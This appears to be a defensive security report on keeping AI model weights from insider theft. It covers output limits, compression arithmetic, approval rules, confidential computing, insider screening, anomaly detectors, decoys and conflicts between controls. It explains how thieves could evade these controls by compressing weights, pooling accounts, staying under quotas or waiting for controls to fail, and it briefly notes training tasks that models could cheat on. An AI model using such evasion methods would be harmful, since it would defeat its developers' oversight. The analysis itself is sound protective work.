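RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs only four bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. A 1 TB model with 16 bits per weight then shrinks to 250 GB. One channel carrying 400 KB an hour would move about 3.5 GB off the server in a year, so stealing the model through it would take about 71 years.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those researchers could copy out the same 250 GB in five months, and 600 GB in a year. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1% of the size of the weights, which is less than 10 GB for this model. Staying within that total over a year would limit each of the 50 accounts to about 17 MB a month.

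This problem gets worse if the stolen copy can be made smaller. Brown and colleagues argue that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability. The table shows what this would mean for a 1 TB model.

| Size of the stolen copy | One channel at 400 KB an hour | One account at 1 GB a month | 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each | Total output of 1% a year |
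|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 GB (four bits per weight) | 71 years | 21 years | 5 months | 25 years |
| 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 18 years | 5 years | 5 weeks | 6 years |
| 10 GB (100 times smaller) | 3 years | 10 months | 6 days | 1 year |

The evidence is better for the 16-fold reduction than for the 100-fold one. At 16-fold, a small model with 1.5 billion weights lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. For much larger reductions, Brown and colleagues cite how closely the shrunken weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the recovered model. They also found that larger models seemed easier to shrink. Nobody has publicly shown that this works on a frontier model, but a company setting a limit meant to last for years shouldn't assume it will fail.

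RAND anticipated some of this in 2024, when it told companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, and preferably smaller still. It also noted that many models have separate "experts", only some of which handle any given token, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. For the 1 TB model, a tenfold margin means planning for a stolen copy of 100 GB, which is still larger than the 62.5 GB in the table.

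Thieves can also get around a limit on each account by combining output from many accounts. A company is very unlikely to have 50 dishonest researchers, but an attacker could get the same output by taking over 50 accounts. A limit on the total output of all accounts applies however many of them thieves use, but one researcher's large experiment can then leave less for everyone else.

Slowing a theft even moderately gives the company more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this by assuming that the company has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, a thief who needs five months succeeds about 22% of the time, and one who needs six days about 94%.

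An insider could do better than this model implies. A researcher who sends out 1 GB of disguised data a month, and never exceeds the quota, may give the security team nothing unusual to detect. But the thief would have less quota left for work, and a colleague might wonder why months of experiments have produced no results. Brown and colleagues also exclude anyone with physical access to the servers, since that person could copy the weights to a USB drive without using the network.

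The approach depends on dangerous models staying large. If a 100 GB model were dangerous enough to need the same protection, 50 accounts could take its 25 GB four-bit copy in two weeks. RAND accepts that output limits might become unworkable if much smaller models became capable enough.

These figures explain part of the experts' disagreement about output limits. A limit can delay a thief by 71 years or by six days, depending on the number of accounts and how small the stolen copy can be.

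### Limits that software can't lift

An administrator who controls the software that enforces an output limit may be able to raise it. At SL4, RAND recommends that hardware enforce the limit, for example with cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. The SL4 limit covers every continuous connection between the outside world and where the company keeps the weights, whereas the SL3 limit covers only researchers who run their own code.

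The suggested maximum is about 5% of the size of the weights a year, though RAND says more research is needed to set the number properly. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, so a thief would need five years to take a four-bit copy. If the thief could compress the model to a hundredth of its size, the theft would take about ten weeks.

This allowance also has to cover the answers that customers pay for. Spread evenly over the year, 50 GB comes to about 12,700 bits a second, or roughly 750 tokens a second at 17 bits each. That might be tolerable for a single server, but it would be far too little for a data centre that serves millions of people.

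RAND allows a protected area to be either a single device or a whole data centre, so a company could serve more customers by dividing its servers into many small areas, each with its own limit. But all the areas would hold the same weights, so an attacker who controlled five could take a different fifth of the four-bit copy from each and have the whole model within a year. The company therefore needs to consider the total data leaving all its areas.

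Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied how to send the same answers in fewer bits, which would let a company set tighter limits without turning customers away. Ordinary compression software reduces most text to about a third of its size, and methods that use a language model to predict the text reduce it to about a tenth. When they asked the model to shorten its answer and then compressed the shorter version, the result was about 3% of the original size. However, customers may not always want a shorter answer.

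Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and uses the replies to revise the draft. Of the answers that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had got right, this corrected 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the small model reconsidering its answers. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23% of its mistakes with help from the large model and 19% when it answered its own questions. On problems from a mathematics competition, it did slightly better without help. Rinberg and colleagues show that very short messages can be useful, but ten bits fall far short of replacing a full answer from the large model. Shortening and compressing answers seems a more practical way to tighten a limit.

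Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes "preliminary" controls on how much data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The company considered them more experimental than its other new controls, most of which followed practice at other security-conscious organisations. If its systems detect unusual outgoing traffic that could be a theft, they can block it.

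The limits weren't yet low enough to do everything Anthropic wanted. It expected that "over time" they would make it very difficult to take the weights out before someone noticed, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of the company. Building the controls had also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect other problems. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step toward that.

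Anthropic gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders, including customers and governments, can't tell whether a theft would take 71 years or a few weeks. Withholding the figure may be sensible, since a thief who knew it could stay just below the limit.

At SL5 the weights are on a completely isolated network, apart from copies inside special hardware. Several people have to review and approve any data that leaves the network, which they should rarely need to do. The data also has to travel on encrypted storage that can hold no more than 1% of the full weights. With these controls, RAND allows up to 50 GB to leave each month, which looks generous next to SL4's limit of 5% a year. Most of the protection comes from the reviewers, who have to recognise a disguised piece of the model.

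### A second person's approval

Anyone who can change an interface's code can remove its limits, so SL3 requires multiparty authorisation for any change to sensitive code. Each time a company needs another full copy of the weights, perhaps for a new data centre, several people must also approve it, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the company records what happens to those copies.

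The rule's benefit depends on how many people have access. If each person again has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one malicious person, but only about a 0.5% chance of including at least two. In a group of 1,000, the chances are about 63% and 26%. The real risk of collusion is probably lower, because two malicious people would still have to find each other and build enough trust to cooperate. Still, a company with 1,000 people who can approve each other's requests probably gets much less from the rule than a company with 100.

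Honest approvers can fail too. If a busy colleague approves one bad request in five without reading it properly, the rule stops four-fifths of a lone insider's attempts, and the insider can choose which colleague to ask. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to get around the rule, whether by forcing a change through, opening the files with a different tool or exploiting a known flaw. At SL3, security staff must also review sensitive actions beforehand, so someone outside the insider's own team checks them.

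SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface code and putting it into effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other while both employees were asleep. The delay gives other people time to see the change and block it. It also protects against two dishonest employees working together, as long as somebody checks the pending changes.

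Anthropic described a similar rule for access to the weights themselves. An employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from another person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Every change to the code that protects the weights must be cryptographically signed, some changes need extra reviews, and particular teams are responsible for the most important parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

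These measures make it harder for one stolen account or one dishonest employee to reach the weights unnoticed. They don't by themselves stop an employee from copying the weights once a colleague has approved a reasonable-sounding request. The standard Anthropic was trying to meet didn't cover insiders who could request this kind of access. The company said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them, and in its announcement it said it would also keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

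### Keeping administrators out of the chip

Encryption can protect the weights in storage or in transit between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can run the model. An administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. That administrator might work for a cloud provider and never go through the interfaces or approvals that apply to researchers.

Confidential computing tries to prevent copying by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, known as a trusted execution environment. RAND says this hardware should create the decryption key itself, never release it, and run only code that the company has audited and signed in advance. That code should decrypt the weights, run the model and send out the answer, but have no way to send out the weights or the key.

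One gap in the method is that the versions available on AI chips in 2024 didn't protect against physical attacks, so a technician with access to the servers might still have been able to copy the weights. RAND made such protection a condition of relying on the method.

Another gap is that the hardware can check whether the company signed a program but not whether the program is safe, so an insider who gets a malicious program signed can use it to release the weights. Confidential computing reduces the power of the people who run the machines, but those who write, audit and sign the code still have a great deal. The two-person rule and the delay are therefore still necessary. The system also accepts only programs the company has already audited, which makes it difficult to accommodate researchers who want to run new code every day.

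Confidential computing still seems to be coming into general use for frontier models. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts in 2026 what would do most for AI security, they ranked implementing it fourth. The experts probably wouldn't have ranked it so highly if the leading developers had already finished implementing it, though the ranking doesn't show how far any particular company has got. Confidential computing wasn't among the main new measures that Anthropic described in 2025.

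### Hardware that never releases the weights

RAND's most ambitious proposal is a device for SL5 that would run or fine-tune the model without releasing the weights. RAND modelled it on hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign a message with a secret key without revealing the key.

With ordinary confidential computing, the limits depend on the signed code. Here the hardware would enforce them, so nobody could remove them by getting a new program approved. The device would also restrict the loss function and other fine-tuning settings, so that a researcher couldn't extract the weights even with as many requests as the device is likely to receive in its lifetime. A tamper-proof case would protect it from anyone who tried to open it.

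If it worked, this would deal with most of the insider problem at the point of use. No employee or group of employees, whatever their seniority or approvals, could access the weights except through a few fixed operations. RAND considered it far more robust than its other approaches, partly because it would be less vulnerable to configuration mistakes.

But the weights would still have to get into the device. A company that can't train a model inside such hardware has to train it elsewhere, and RAND would put that work on a completely isolated network. The people who train the model and study its internals would still work where the weights are exposed, with guards, searches and limits on what can leave to protect the weights. The device also wouldn't stop people from misusing the model through the operations it allows.

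When RAND proposed the device in 2024, many questions about it were open, several of them because a model is much larger than a key. A key fits in one module, but a frontier model occupies many chips that have to exchange large amounts of data quickly. The designers would have to decide how devices could share weights during training, and whether one device could copy its weights to another when a company suddenly needed more capacity. Each such function would make the device more useful but give an attacker another possible way to get the weights out. It was also unclear how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the results of training and use.

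Two years later, the device was still a goal. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance. In 2025, Thiergart asked the even more basic question of whether a company could keep running its models for users at all under SL5. If it couldn't, a developer that wanted to stop the most capable states from stealing a model might have to choose between protecting the model and selling it.

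## Can screening and monitoring identify a malicious insider?

Nobody has yet built hardware that never releases the weights, so some researchers and engineers still have enough access to copy them. Companies therefore also try to identify who might do so by checking applicants' backgrounds, asking colleagues to report worrying behaviour and using software to search for unusual activity. These measures catch some thieves and probably discourage others, but they can't reliably identify a malicious insider, largely because so few employees are malicious.

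### What an insider threat programme contains

RAND introduces insider threat programmes at SL3. At this level, a company checks the background of every employee, and every six months it extensively screens those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. It teaches staff what counts as suspicious and how to report it. Ideally, the security team also tests whether employees report suspicious approaches by staging some.

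The company tells staff that it monitors their dealings with the weights, to deter theft. RAND suggests also warning them that the company will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even through negligence. Asking people to sign a statement about this seems to improve compliance. Security staff inspect samples of what goes into and out of the systems holding the weights, and software checks for changes such as a jump in outgoing data or unusually long connections.

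At SL4, the programme has two tiers. Everyone who can use the company's network or code must follow rules like those in the US National Insider Threat Policy, which the government requires for handling classified data. People with direct access to the weights are subject to something closer to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. That would involve some monitoring of the employees themselves and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. Staff also get instructions for reporting outside the company, for example to the FBI if the suspect is a senior official.

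SL4 adds occasional integrity tests, which can be questionnaires about honesty or staged opportunities to break a rule. RAND says that it is unclear how well these tests predict behaviour, but that some forms have deterred misconduct.

At SL5, nobody may work with the protected system alone, however trusted they are. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten or extort. Neither measure requires the company to guess who is disloyal, which is a great advantage because disloyalty is hard to detect.

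### Why most people flagged are innocent

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are malicious. It uses a test that catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On average, the results look like this:

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 100 | 104 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 4,895 | 4,896 |

Only about one in 23 of the people flagged is malicious. The test is fairly accurate, but honest employees outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If there were one malicious employee instead of five, fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be malicious.

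A flag still raises the chance that someone is malicious from 0.1% to about 4%, which may justify a closer look but is far too low to justify dismissal. If each closer look takes 20 hours, 104 of them will occupy one investigator for about a year. For half of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of honest staff.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. An equally accurate test would then flag about six of the 104 people, four of them malicious. In practice, whatever made an honest person look suspicious the first time, such as working odd hours or having relatives abroad, may make them look suspicious again.

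False alarms also accumulate. If a company repeats the test every six months and each result is independent, the test will have flagged about 18% of honest staff at least once after five years. That is more than 900 people out of 5,000, or about 31 of the 170 people who would have special access under RAND's suggested caps. Screening only the smaller group leaves few enough cases to investigate carefully, but a flag is no more likely to be right unless malicious people are more common in that group.

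Screening and monitoring can deter theft even if nearly everyone they flag is innocent. An employee who believes the company would catch 90% of thieves may decide not to steal. That belief matters more than the true catch rate, and the company can maintain it only if people occasionally see the checks work. Deterrence is weaker against someone whose family is under threat or a trained spy who expects to pass the checks.

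### The polygraph as a warning

American government agencies have used the polygraph, or lie detector, to look for spies among their own staff. It records bodily responses while a person answers questions. A National Research Council committee reviewed the research for the US Energy Department, whose laboratories had to screen people in sensitive jobs this way. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the committee's report, called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

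The polygraph performs better in criminal investigations than in staff screening, because the examiner can ask about a specific event. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), a news release on the review, says that in such cases it separates lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly. An examiner screening staff has no specific event to ask about and must ask something more general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. The National Research Council notes that neither the examiner nor the person being examined may know what would make the answer true. A researcher who once described a failed experiment to a friend at another company might feel he was lying if he answered no.

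An article with the same title as the National Academies' 2002 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, describes an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to detect 80% of spies would catch eight. If 2% of honest employees also failed, the test would wrongly flag about 200 people, and if 10% failed, about 1,000. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the review committee, explained in IT World Canada that a low threshold labels many truthful people as deceptive, while a high one misses too many deceptive people. That article also mentions studies suggesting that people can alter their responses by silently counting backwards.

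Managers then have to choose between stalling or sacrificing the careers of many loyal employees, as the National Research Council puts it, and paying for long investigations to find the few real threats.

In September 2003 the Energy Department's deputy secretary proposed limiting mandatory polygraph screening to staff with regular access to the most sensitive information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003), this would reduce the number of people potentially affected from more than 20,000 to about 4,500. If the test wrongly flagged 2% of honest people, the number flagged would fall from about 400 to 90.

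According to IT World Canada, private companies are not allowed to use the polygraph, so an American AI developer probably couldn't introduce one. It could easily buy software that scores employees' messages for signs of disloyalty, but the same arithmetic would apply. CBS News reported that Fienberg also warned against overconfidence in the polygraph, which may lead an organisation to neglect other safeguards, such as periodic security reviews.

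### What colleagues notice

RAND supports its advice on reporting with a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of convicted cases, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. The figure comes from *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which studied 83 people who had removed the department's documents, data or other resources without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded the public information on each case, and a third settled disagreements.

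In 32 of the 83 cases, someone had noticed concerning behaviour or a change in behaviour, and in 23 of those, someone reported it. Twenty-one insiders had talked about what they were doing to someone, usually a friend or colleague, who was neither an accomplice nor their contact in a foreign service.

These numbers support having an easy way to report concerns. A company can't use them to interpret a report, because the study includes only people who stole, with no honest employees for comparison. Suppose 5% of honest staff behave in ways that would worry a colleague, perhaps because of a divorce or an argument with a manager. In the company of 5,000, colleagues would notice about two of the five malicious insiders and about 250 honest people.

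The cases come from public records of people who got caught. Thieves who behave normally may be harder to catch, in which case the true proportion that colleagues notice is below 40%. The records could also leave out warnings that someone gave, which would tend to make the 40% figure too low.

The study's findings on background checks are more discouraging. For 74 of the 83 people, there was no evidence that they had chosen their jobs in order to steal. Most became malicious after any hiring check would have taken place. In 20 cases, a problem at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a security clearance, contributed to the decision to steal. Jaros and colleagues therefore recommend that managers who discipline staff learn to calm conflicts, and that organisations find better ways to help people return to normal work afterwards.

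Money was the most common motive, but few of the thieves seemed to be in financial trouble. Jaros and colleagues attribute these thefts to greed rather than debt, so checking employees' debts would have missed many of the thieves.

Carnegie Mellon University has also studied past insider cases, initially with the US Secret Service. The *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006), from CERT, the university's computer security centre, turned that research into practical advice, and RAND recommends a later edition. Much of the advice, such as logging and auditing what employees do online and closing their accounts when they leave, doesn't require anyone to predict behaviour. Studies of past incidents are good for finding gaps in these safeguards, but they can't show how often an honest employee would look suspicious.

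Nuclear facilities have guarded dangerous material for longer than AI companies have guarded model weights. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects ten case studies of mistakes in dealing with insiders. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, and Bunn and Sagan believe the same is true of the rest. But we can infer very little about employees in general from this, because almost all of them may be honest even if every theft involves an insider.

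Organisations learn slowly from each other's insider cases because they seldom share them. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear operators routinely exchange reports on safety accidents but have nothing comparable for security. In *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), a transcript of a discussion, one of the two contrasted casinos and diamond mines, which expect staff to steal, with high-security organisations that have a strong sense of loyalty. Staff at leading AI companies often believe in their company's mission, so these companies could easily make the same mistake as those high-security organisations and assume that a trusted colleague wouldn't steal.

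### Software that looks for unusual behaviour

Researchers who build software to detect insiders rarely have real data, so many use the artificial CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset. Its simulated honest employees act at random according to set probabilities, which makes them far more predictable than real people. According to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), programs tested this way often have reported false alarm rates of around 1% and may do worse in a large company. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms a day at a company that recorded ten million events daily.

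Facade, a system that Google has used since 2018, was tested in conditions closer to real ones. For each event, such as someone opening a document, the system describes the employee by the colleagues they meet, review code with or share a manager with. It describes the document by the people who have opened it before. Two neural networks turn these descriptions into points in the same mathematical space, and training moves the points together when they come from a genuine event. If the points for a new event are far apart, Facade treats the event as suspicious. Google has too few real attacks to train on, so it creates artificial ones by pairing employees with resources at random.

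For the test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. In one of the four scenarios, the goal was to find information about AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Their activity was mixed with that of a company that has more than 100,000 full-time employees and records about ten billion events a year.

When analysts could examine the ten most suspicious people each day, the system found three or four of the 15 attackers. That is impressive for a search through so many people, but the system missed the other 11 or 12. The result also assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they examine. In a year with only one real insider, active for two weeks, the company might have about a one in four chance of finding that person, and its analysts would carry out about 3,650 examinations.

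Examining single events would take more work. One attack event ranked in the top three per million, but at Google analysts would still have to check about 80 events a day to find it. They would have to check thousands to detect most of the simulated attacks' targets.

The test also leaves out researchers who already work with the weights every day, the insiders who matter most for weight security. Kantchelian and colleagues assume that a malicious employee behaves unusually for someone in that job, and they asked the volunteers to look outside their own areas. These researchers would not need to do that. Facade also ignores what a person does with a resource, so it may not distinguish running a model from copying its file.

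The Defense Department cases suggest that insiders often steal material within their clearance. Jaros and colleagues could compare clearance and stolen material for 23 people, and none had taken anything classified above their clearance. Linwei Ding, too, took files that his job at Google allowed him to see, so a system that looks for unusual access may have had little to detect.

A long-running theft can come to look normal. Google tested this by adding the volunteers' attacks to the training data as if they were honest work. Facade could still find some attacks when each appeared up to 16 times, but it did worse than chance when each appeared 256 times.

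For weights, monitoring the amount of data leaving probably makes more sense. Kantchelian and colleagues dismiss this approach because it misses the theft of a single valuable document and detects larger thefts only after they happen. But someone stealing weights has to move a great deal of data, which should stand out unless they can move it slowly enough to stay within a normal quota. At SL4, RAND goes further and requires every communication with the protected system to match one of a small set of known uses, with an alert for anything else. This should work only where few kinds of activity are legitimate, and RAND doubts that a company could apply it everywhere.

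Google says Facade detected several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of operation. Outsiders can't check this or the test results, because the company considers the data too sensitive to share.

### Decoys and staged thefts

A decoy, also called a honeypot, is something no honest person has a reason to touch. In RAND's example, the company puts a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee is authorised to use. If anyone opens the file, the security team gets an alert. Most employees don't know which decoys exist. RAND includes decoys at SL3 and asks for better-made and closely watched ones at SL4.

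Decoys are useful because they raise few false alarms. Suppose a decoy tempts only one in ten malicious insiders, and one honest employee in 5,000 opens it by accident. In the company with five malicious insiders, about one alert in three would point to a malicious insider, compared with one in 23 for the earlier test. The decoy misses nine in ten malicious insiders, but its alerts are worth investigating immediately.

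RAND notes that many experts nevertheless think decoys are ineffective. It doesn't give their reasons, but an insider who works with the real weights knows where they are and has no use for a suspicious copy on an unfamiliar server. A decoy is more likely to catch an intruder with a stolen password, or an employee from another department who has to search for the weights. Decoys are a cheap addition to other controls, but a company would be unwise to conclude that nobody is stealing just because nobody has accessed them.

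A company can learn more about insiders by staging a theft. At SL3, RAND wants outside testers to receive an employee's login details, so that they start where an insider would. They can also ask for any access that would help them test another part of the system. The company fails the test if they defeat one independent layer of security, even if the other layers would have stopped them.

Such an exercise avoids the base-rate problem because it tests what an employee could do, regardless of intent. If the testers can copy the weights with an ordinary researcher's account, then every researcher can, and the company can fix the gap without suspecting anyone. But hired testers lack the knowledge that employees pick up over years, such as which alarms the security team ignores. They also don't risk prison, so they can't show how well fear of punishment deters theft. Google's volunteers knew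 the company well, but company policy forbade them to take any data out, so their exercise tested only the search for information.

Random searches also treat everyone alike. In the Defense Department study, 24 of the 45 people whose methods are known hid material in a bag or on their bodies, and Jaros and colleagues recommend random inspections where possible. If guards search one person in 20, someone who takes out documents 20 times has a 64% chance of being searched at least once, but someone who leaves once with the weights on a hard drive has only a 5% chance. Guards therefore need to search everyone who leaves the most secure rooms.

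### Suspicion by nationality

Mint reports that some American officials see Chinese employees as a security weakness. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. A company that treated all these employees as suspects would have to investigate a large part of its research staff.

Nationality would be a poor test even if the risk really were higher among people from one country. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 employees come from that country and include three of the five malicious insiders. The rate in this group would be 3.5 times the rate among everyone else, but a company that investigated only this group would suspect 1,497 honest people and miss two of the malicious insiders.

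Jaros and colleagues found no demographic profile for the people they studied, except that nearly all were men. Of the 57 whose citizenship they could establish, 40 were native-born Americans and 17 had become citizens later. Without knowing each group's share of the whole workforce, we can't tell whether either was more likely to steal, but anyone looking only at immigrants would have missed most of the 57.

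Foreign governments do pressure people through their relatives. RAND cites a news report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. An employee in that position is a victim who needs help, and the company needs to hear about the threat early. People are unlikely to come forward if they expect their employer to treat the threat as evidence against them. The support that RAND proposes at SL5 seems better than suspicion, and a company could offer some of it long before reaching that level.

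### Privacy and trust

Screening every six months could cover an employee's debts, drinking, relationships and private messages. The Defense Department study gives little reason to go that far. It compared the 83 people's behaviour with the official grounds for refusing a security clearance. Alcohol problems appeared in 12 cases, drug problems in 12, problems with sexual behaviour in 11 and financial problems in 21. Public records probably miss some private problems, but most of these thieves would have passed a check for any one of these four.

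The files a company collects to screen its staff can also be stolen. RAND describes how hackers based in China used a subcontractor's login to break into the US government's personnel office and reach tens of millions of background investigation records. If an AI company stored its researchers' secrets, someone who stole them could use them for blackmail.

Monitoring can be less intrusive. Facade doesn't read documents, and it ignores meetings marked private. It still builds a detailed picture of who works with whom, which some people will dislike. But employees can reasonably expect less privacy when they handle the weights than when they write to a friend, so a company can closely monitor how they use the weights and mostly leave their personal messages alone.

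Losing employees' trust can weaken security as well as make work unpleasant. Colleagues' reports are one of the more promising sources of warnings, and people who resent the security team may stop making them. A wrongful investigation could also be the kind of setback at work that preceded some of the thefts in the Defense Department study. A company can reduce this harm by responding to a flag first with a quiet conversation or a closer look at the logs. If it has to suspend someone's access, it can do so without announcing a reason and restore it promptly once the doubt is resolved.

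RAND's advice to threaten prosecution even for negligence seems risky for the same reason. An engineer who accidentally leaves a copy of the weights on the wrong server should tell the security team within minutes, but is less likely to do so if it might lead to a criminal case. RAND takes a better approach to lost laptops, which it wants staff to be able to report easily and without blame.

### Whistleblowers who look like thieves

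An employee who believes that a company is hiding a danger may collect documents from other teams, avoid telling managers and contact a journalist. This looks like the start of a theft to monitoring software and to many managers. Official research doesn't always separate whistleblowing from theft either. Jaros and colleagues include Thomas Drake among their 83 perpetrators and say that he leaked classified information because he opposed domestic spying. Three of the 83 gave material to journalists.

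The danger is greatest if the managers whom a whistleblower accuses also control the insider programme. They could use it to find out who complained, or describe the complaint as disloyalty. RAND's SL4 rule on reporting outside the company is a partial remedy because it provides for cases in which staff may have to bypass senior officials. But it covers only suspected improper access to the weights, not other concerns such as a concealed safety test.

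A malicious insider could claim to be a whistleblower, and a spy could recruit someone by posing as a watchdog, so a company can't drop an investigation just because the person claims to be acting in the public interest. What the person took matters a great deal, because a few memos or test results may be enough to reveal a hidden danger, but it is hard to think of a disclosure that would require a copy of the weights. A company can therefore strictly limit the copying of weights while giving employees a protected way to show documents to someone independent of their managers.

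## Why is it hard to run all the controls at once?

Staff screening, monitoring, limits on copying, a safe channel for complaints and many other controls all have to work at the same time. RAND's 2026 plan for SL3, the first level that should stop insiders, contains 262 controls. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all 262 work at once only 7% of the time (0.99²⁶²), and on average between two and three are down. If each works 99.9% of the time, the figure rises to 77%. Reaching 95% would require each control to be down for less than two hours a year, which is unrealistic because many controls depend on people to read logs or check requests.

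An insider can also wait for a day when a control is down, and may know which one it is. If failures on different days are independent, then even with 99.9% reliability, the chance that every control works on all of ten days is 7%.

These figures overstate the danger because controls overlap, so a single failure often doesn't open a path to the weights. Suppose the 262 controls form 131 pairs, and a path opens only when both controls in a pair are down. If each control works 99% of the time, a path is open only about 1.3% of the time.

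Shared causes of failure remove much of this benefit. An administrator's mistake or a team's haste before a launch can switch off two controls at once. If one failure in ten disables both controls in its pair, at least one pair is down 13% of the time, ten times as often as without shared causes.

Shared causes also make controls fail at the same time. If failures came in batches of 26, but the average number of controls down stayed the same, all of the company's controls would work 90% of the time, and at least one batch would be down the other 10%. An auditor who came on a random day would probably find nothing wrong.

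The remedy depends on how failures are connected. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes failures with a common outside cause from failures that trigger one another. If one administrator's password opens several controls, the company can divide those controls among several administrators. If a crashed login service makes other systems let everyone in, the company can set those systems to refuse everyone instead, which is safer but stops work whenever the service crashes.

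### Reasonable controls that conflict

At SL3, RAND recommends that any code that reads the weights provide only simple forms of access, but much of the software for debugging a model or studying its internals assumes full access. The company can move researchers who need this software to an isolated room, but then every new tool needs approval before they can use it there. Some of these researchers are testing whether the model is safe, so a control that protects the weights can slow safety work.

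Fast repairs conflict with careful review. RAND asks for very frequent software updates at SL3 and for a delay before changes to the interface code take effect at SL4. A company at SL4 has to do both. If it finds a serious flaw in that code 20 times a year and waits 24 hours to install each repair, it runs with a known flaw for up to 20 days a year. It could shut down the interface each time, which would stop research, or let urgent repairs skip the delay, which would give an insider a way around the review.

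This conflict is probably getting worse. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns that AI is letting people find and exploit flaws faster, so delaying an update by a day may be riskier now than when RAND wrote its list. But installing every update immediately is also dangerous. SolarWinds' customers let attackers in by installing an update the attackers had tampered with.

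Lists of approved software create a similar problem. RAND wants an inventory of all software at SL3, and as little outside code as possible around the weights. Machine-learning programs typically rely on outside packages, which rely on more packages. If a research program uses 300 packages and each changes once a month, reviewers have about ten new versions to check every day. If they approve these without reading the code, the list offers little protection, but if reviews take weeks, researchers have to use old versions that may have known flaws.

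Keeping encryption keys secret can make it harder to keep them available. RAND's SL1 list includes backup and recovery tools, but SL5 doesn't allow the company to keep a backup method of retrieving its keys. If the hardware that holds a key fails, the company can't decrypt that copy of the weights. It could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, even without a theft. Storing the key in devices at several sites would reduce this risk, but would give attackers more devices to target.

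Dividing up information, as in RAND's framework for research insights, can also mean that staff report suspicious behaviour less often. An engineer who knows nothing about a colleague's project is less likely to notice that the colleague has no reason to copy a file.

Monitoring adds software and people that the company must also trust. A program that watches every server needs broad access to those servers, which makes it valuable to an attacker. The staff who run it know what the company can detect, so they are well placed to avoid detection. RAND asks for hardware protection of the monitoring logs at SL4. This makes it harder to erase evidence, but doesn't stop staff from learning what the monitoring misses.

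Each new monitor also takes up people's time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this problem in the automated review of its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. The review looked for tasks that a model could cheat on, and a person had to decide how to handle each one it flagged. By spring 2026, staff were creating environments faster than the company could vet them. Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms, which left flawed ones in training for longer. The flaws affected model behaviour and did not involve theft, but a security team that adds alarms without adding investigators could have the same problem.

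Employees sometimes resolve a conflict themselves by getting around the control. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004), the design researcher Don Norman calls this the "dedicated worker" problem. People prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. The most committed staff do it because finishing the work on time feels more real to them than a possible theft. Norman doesn't expect training to solve this, because well-trained security professionals do it too.

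### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, American nuclear sites quickly began to deploy more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan called this the simplest and most tempting response and warned that it could backfire. Engineers build in redundancy by adding spare parts, so that a system keeps working when one part fails. Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might not work the same way.

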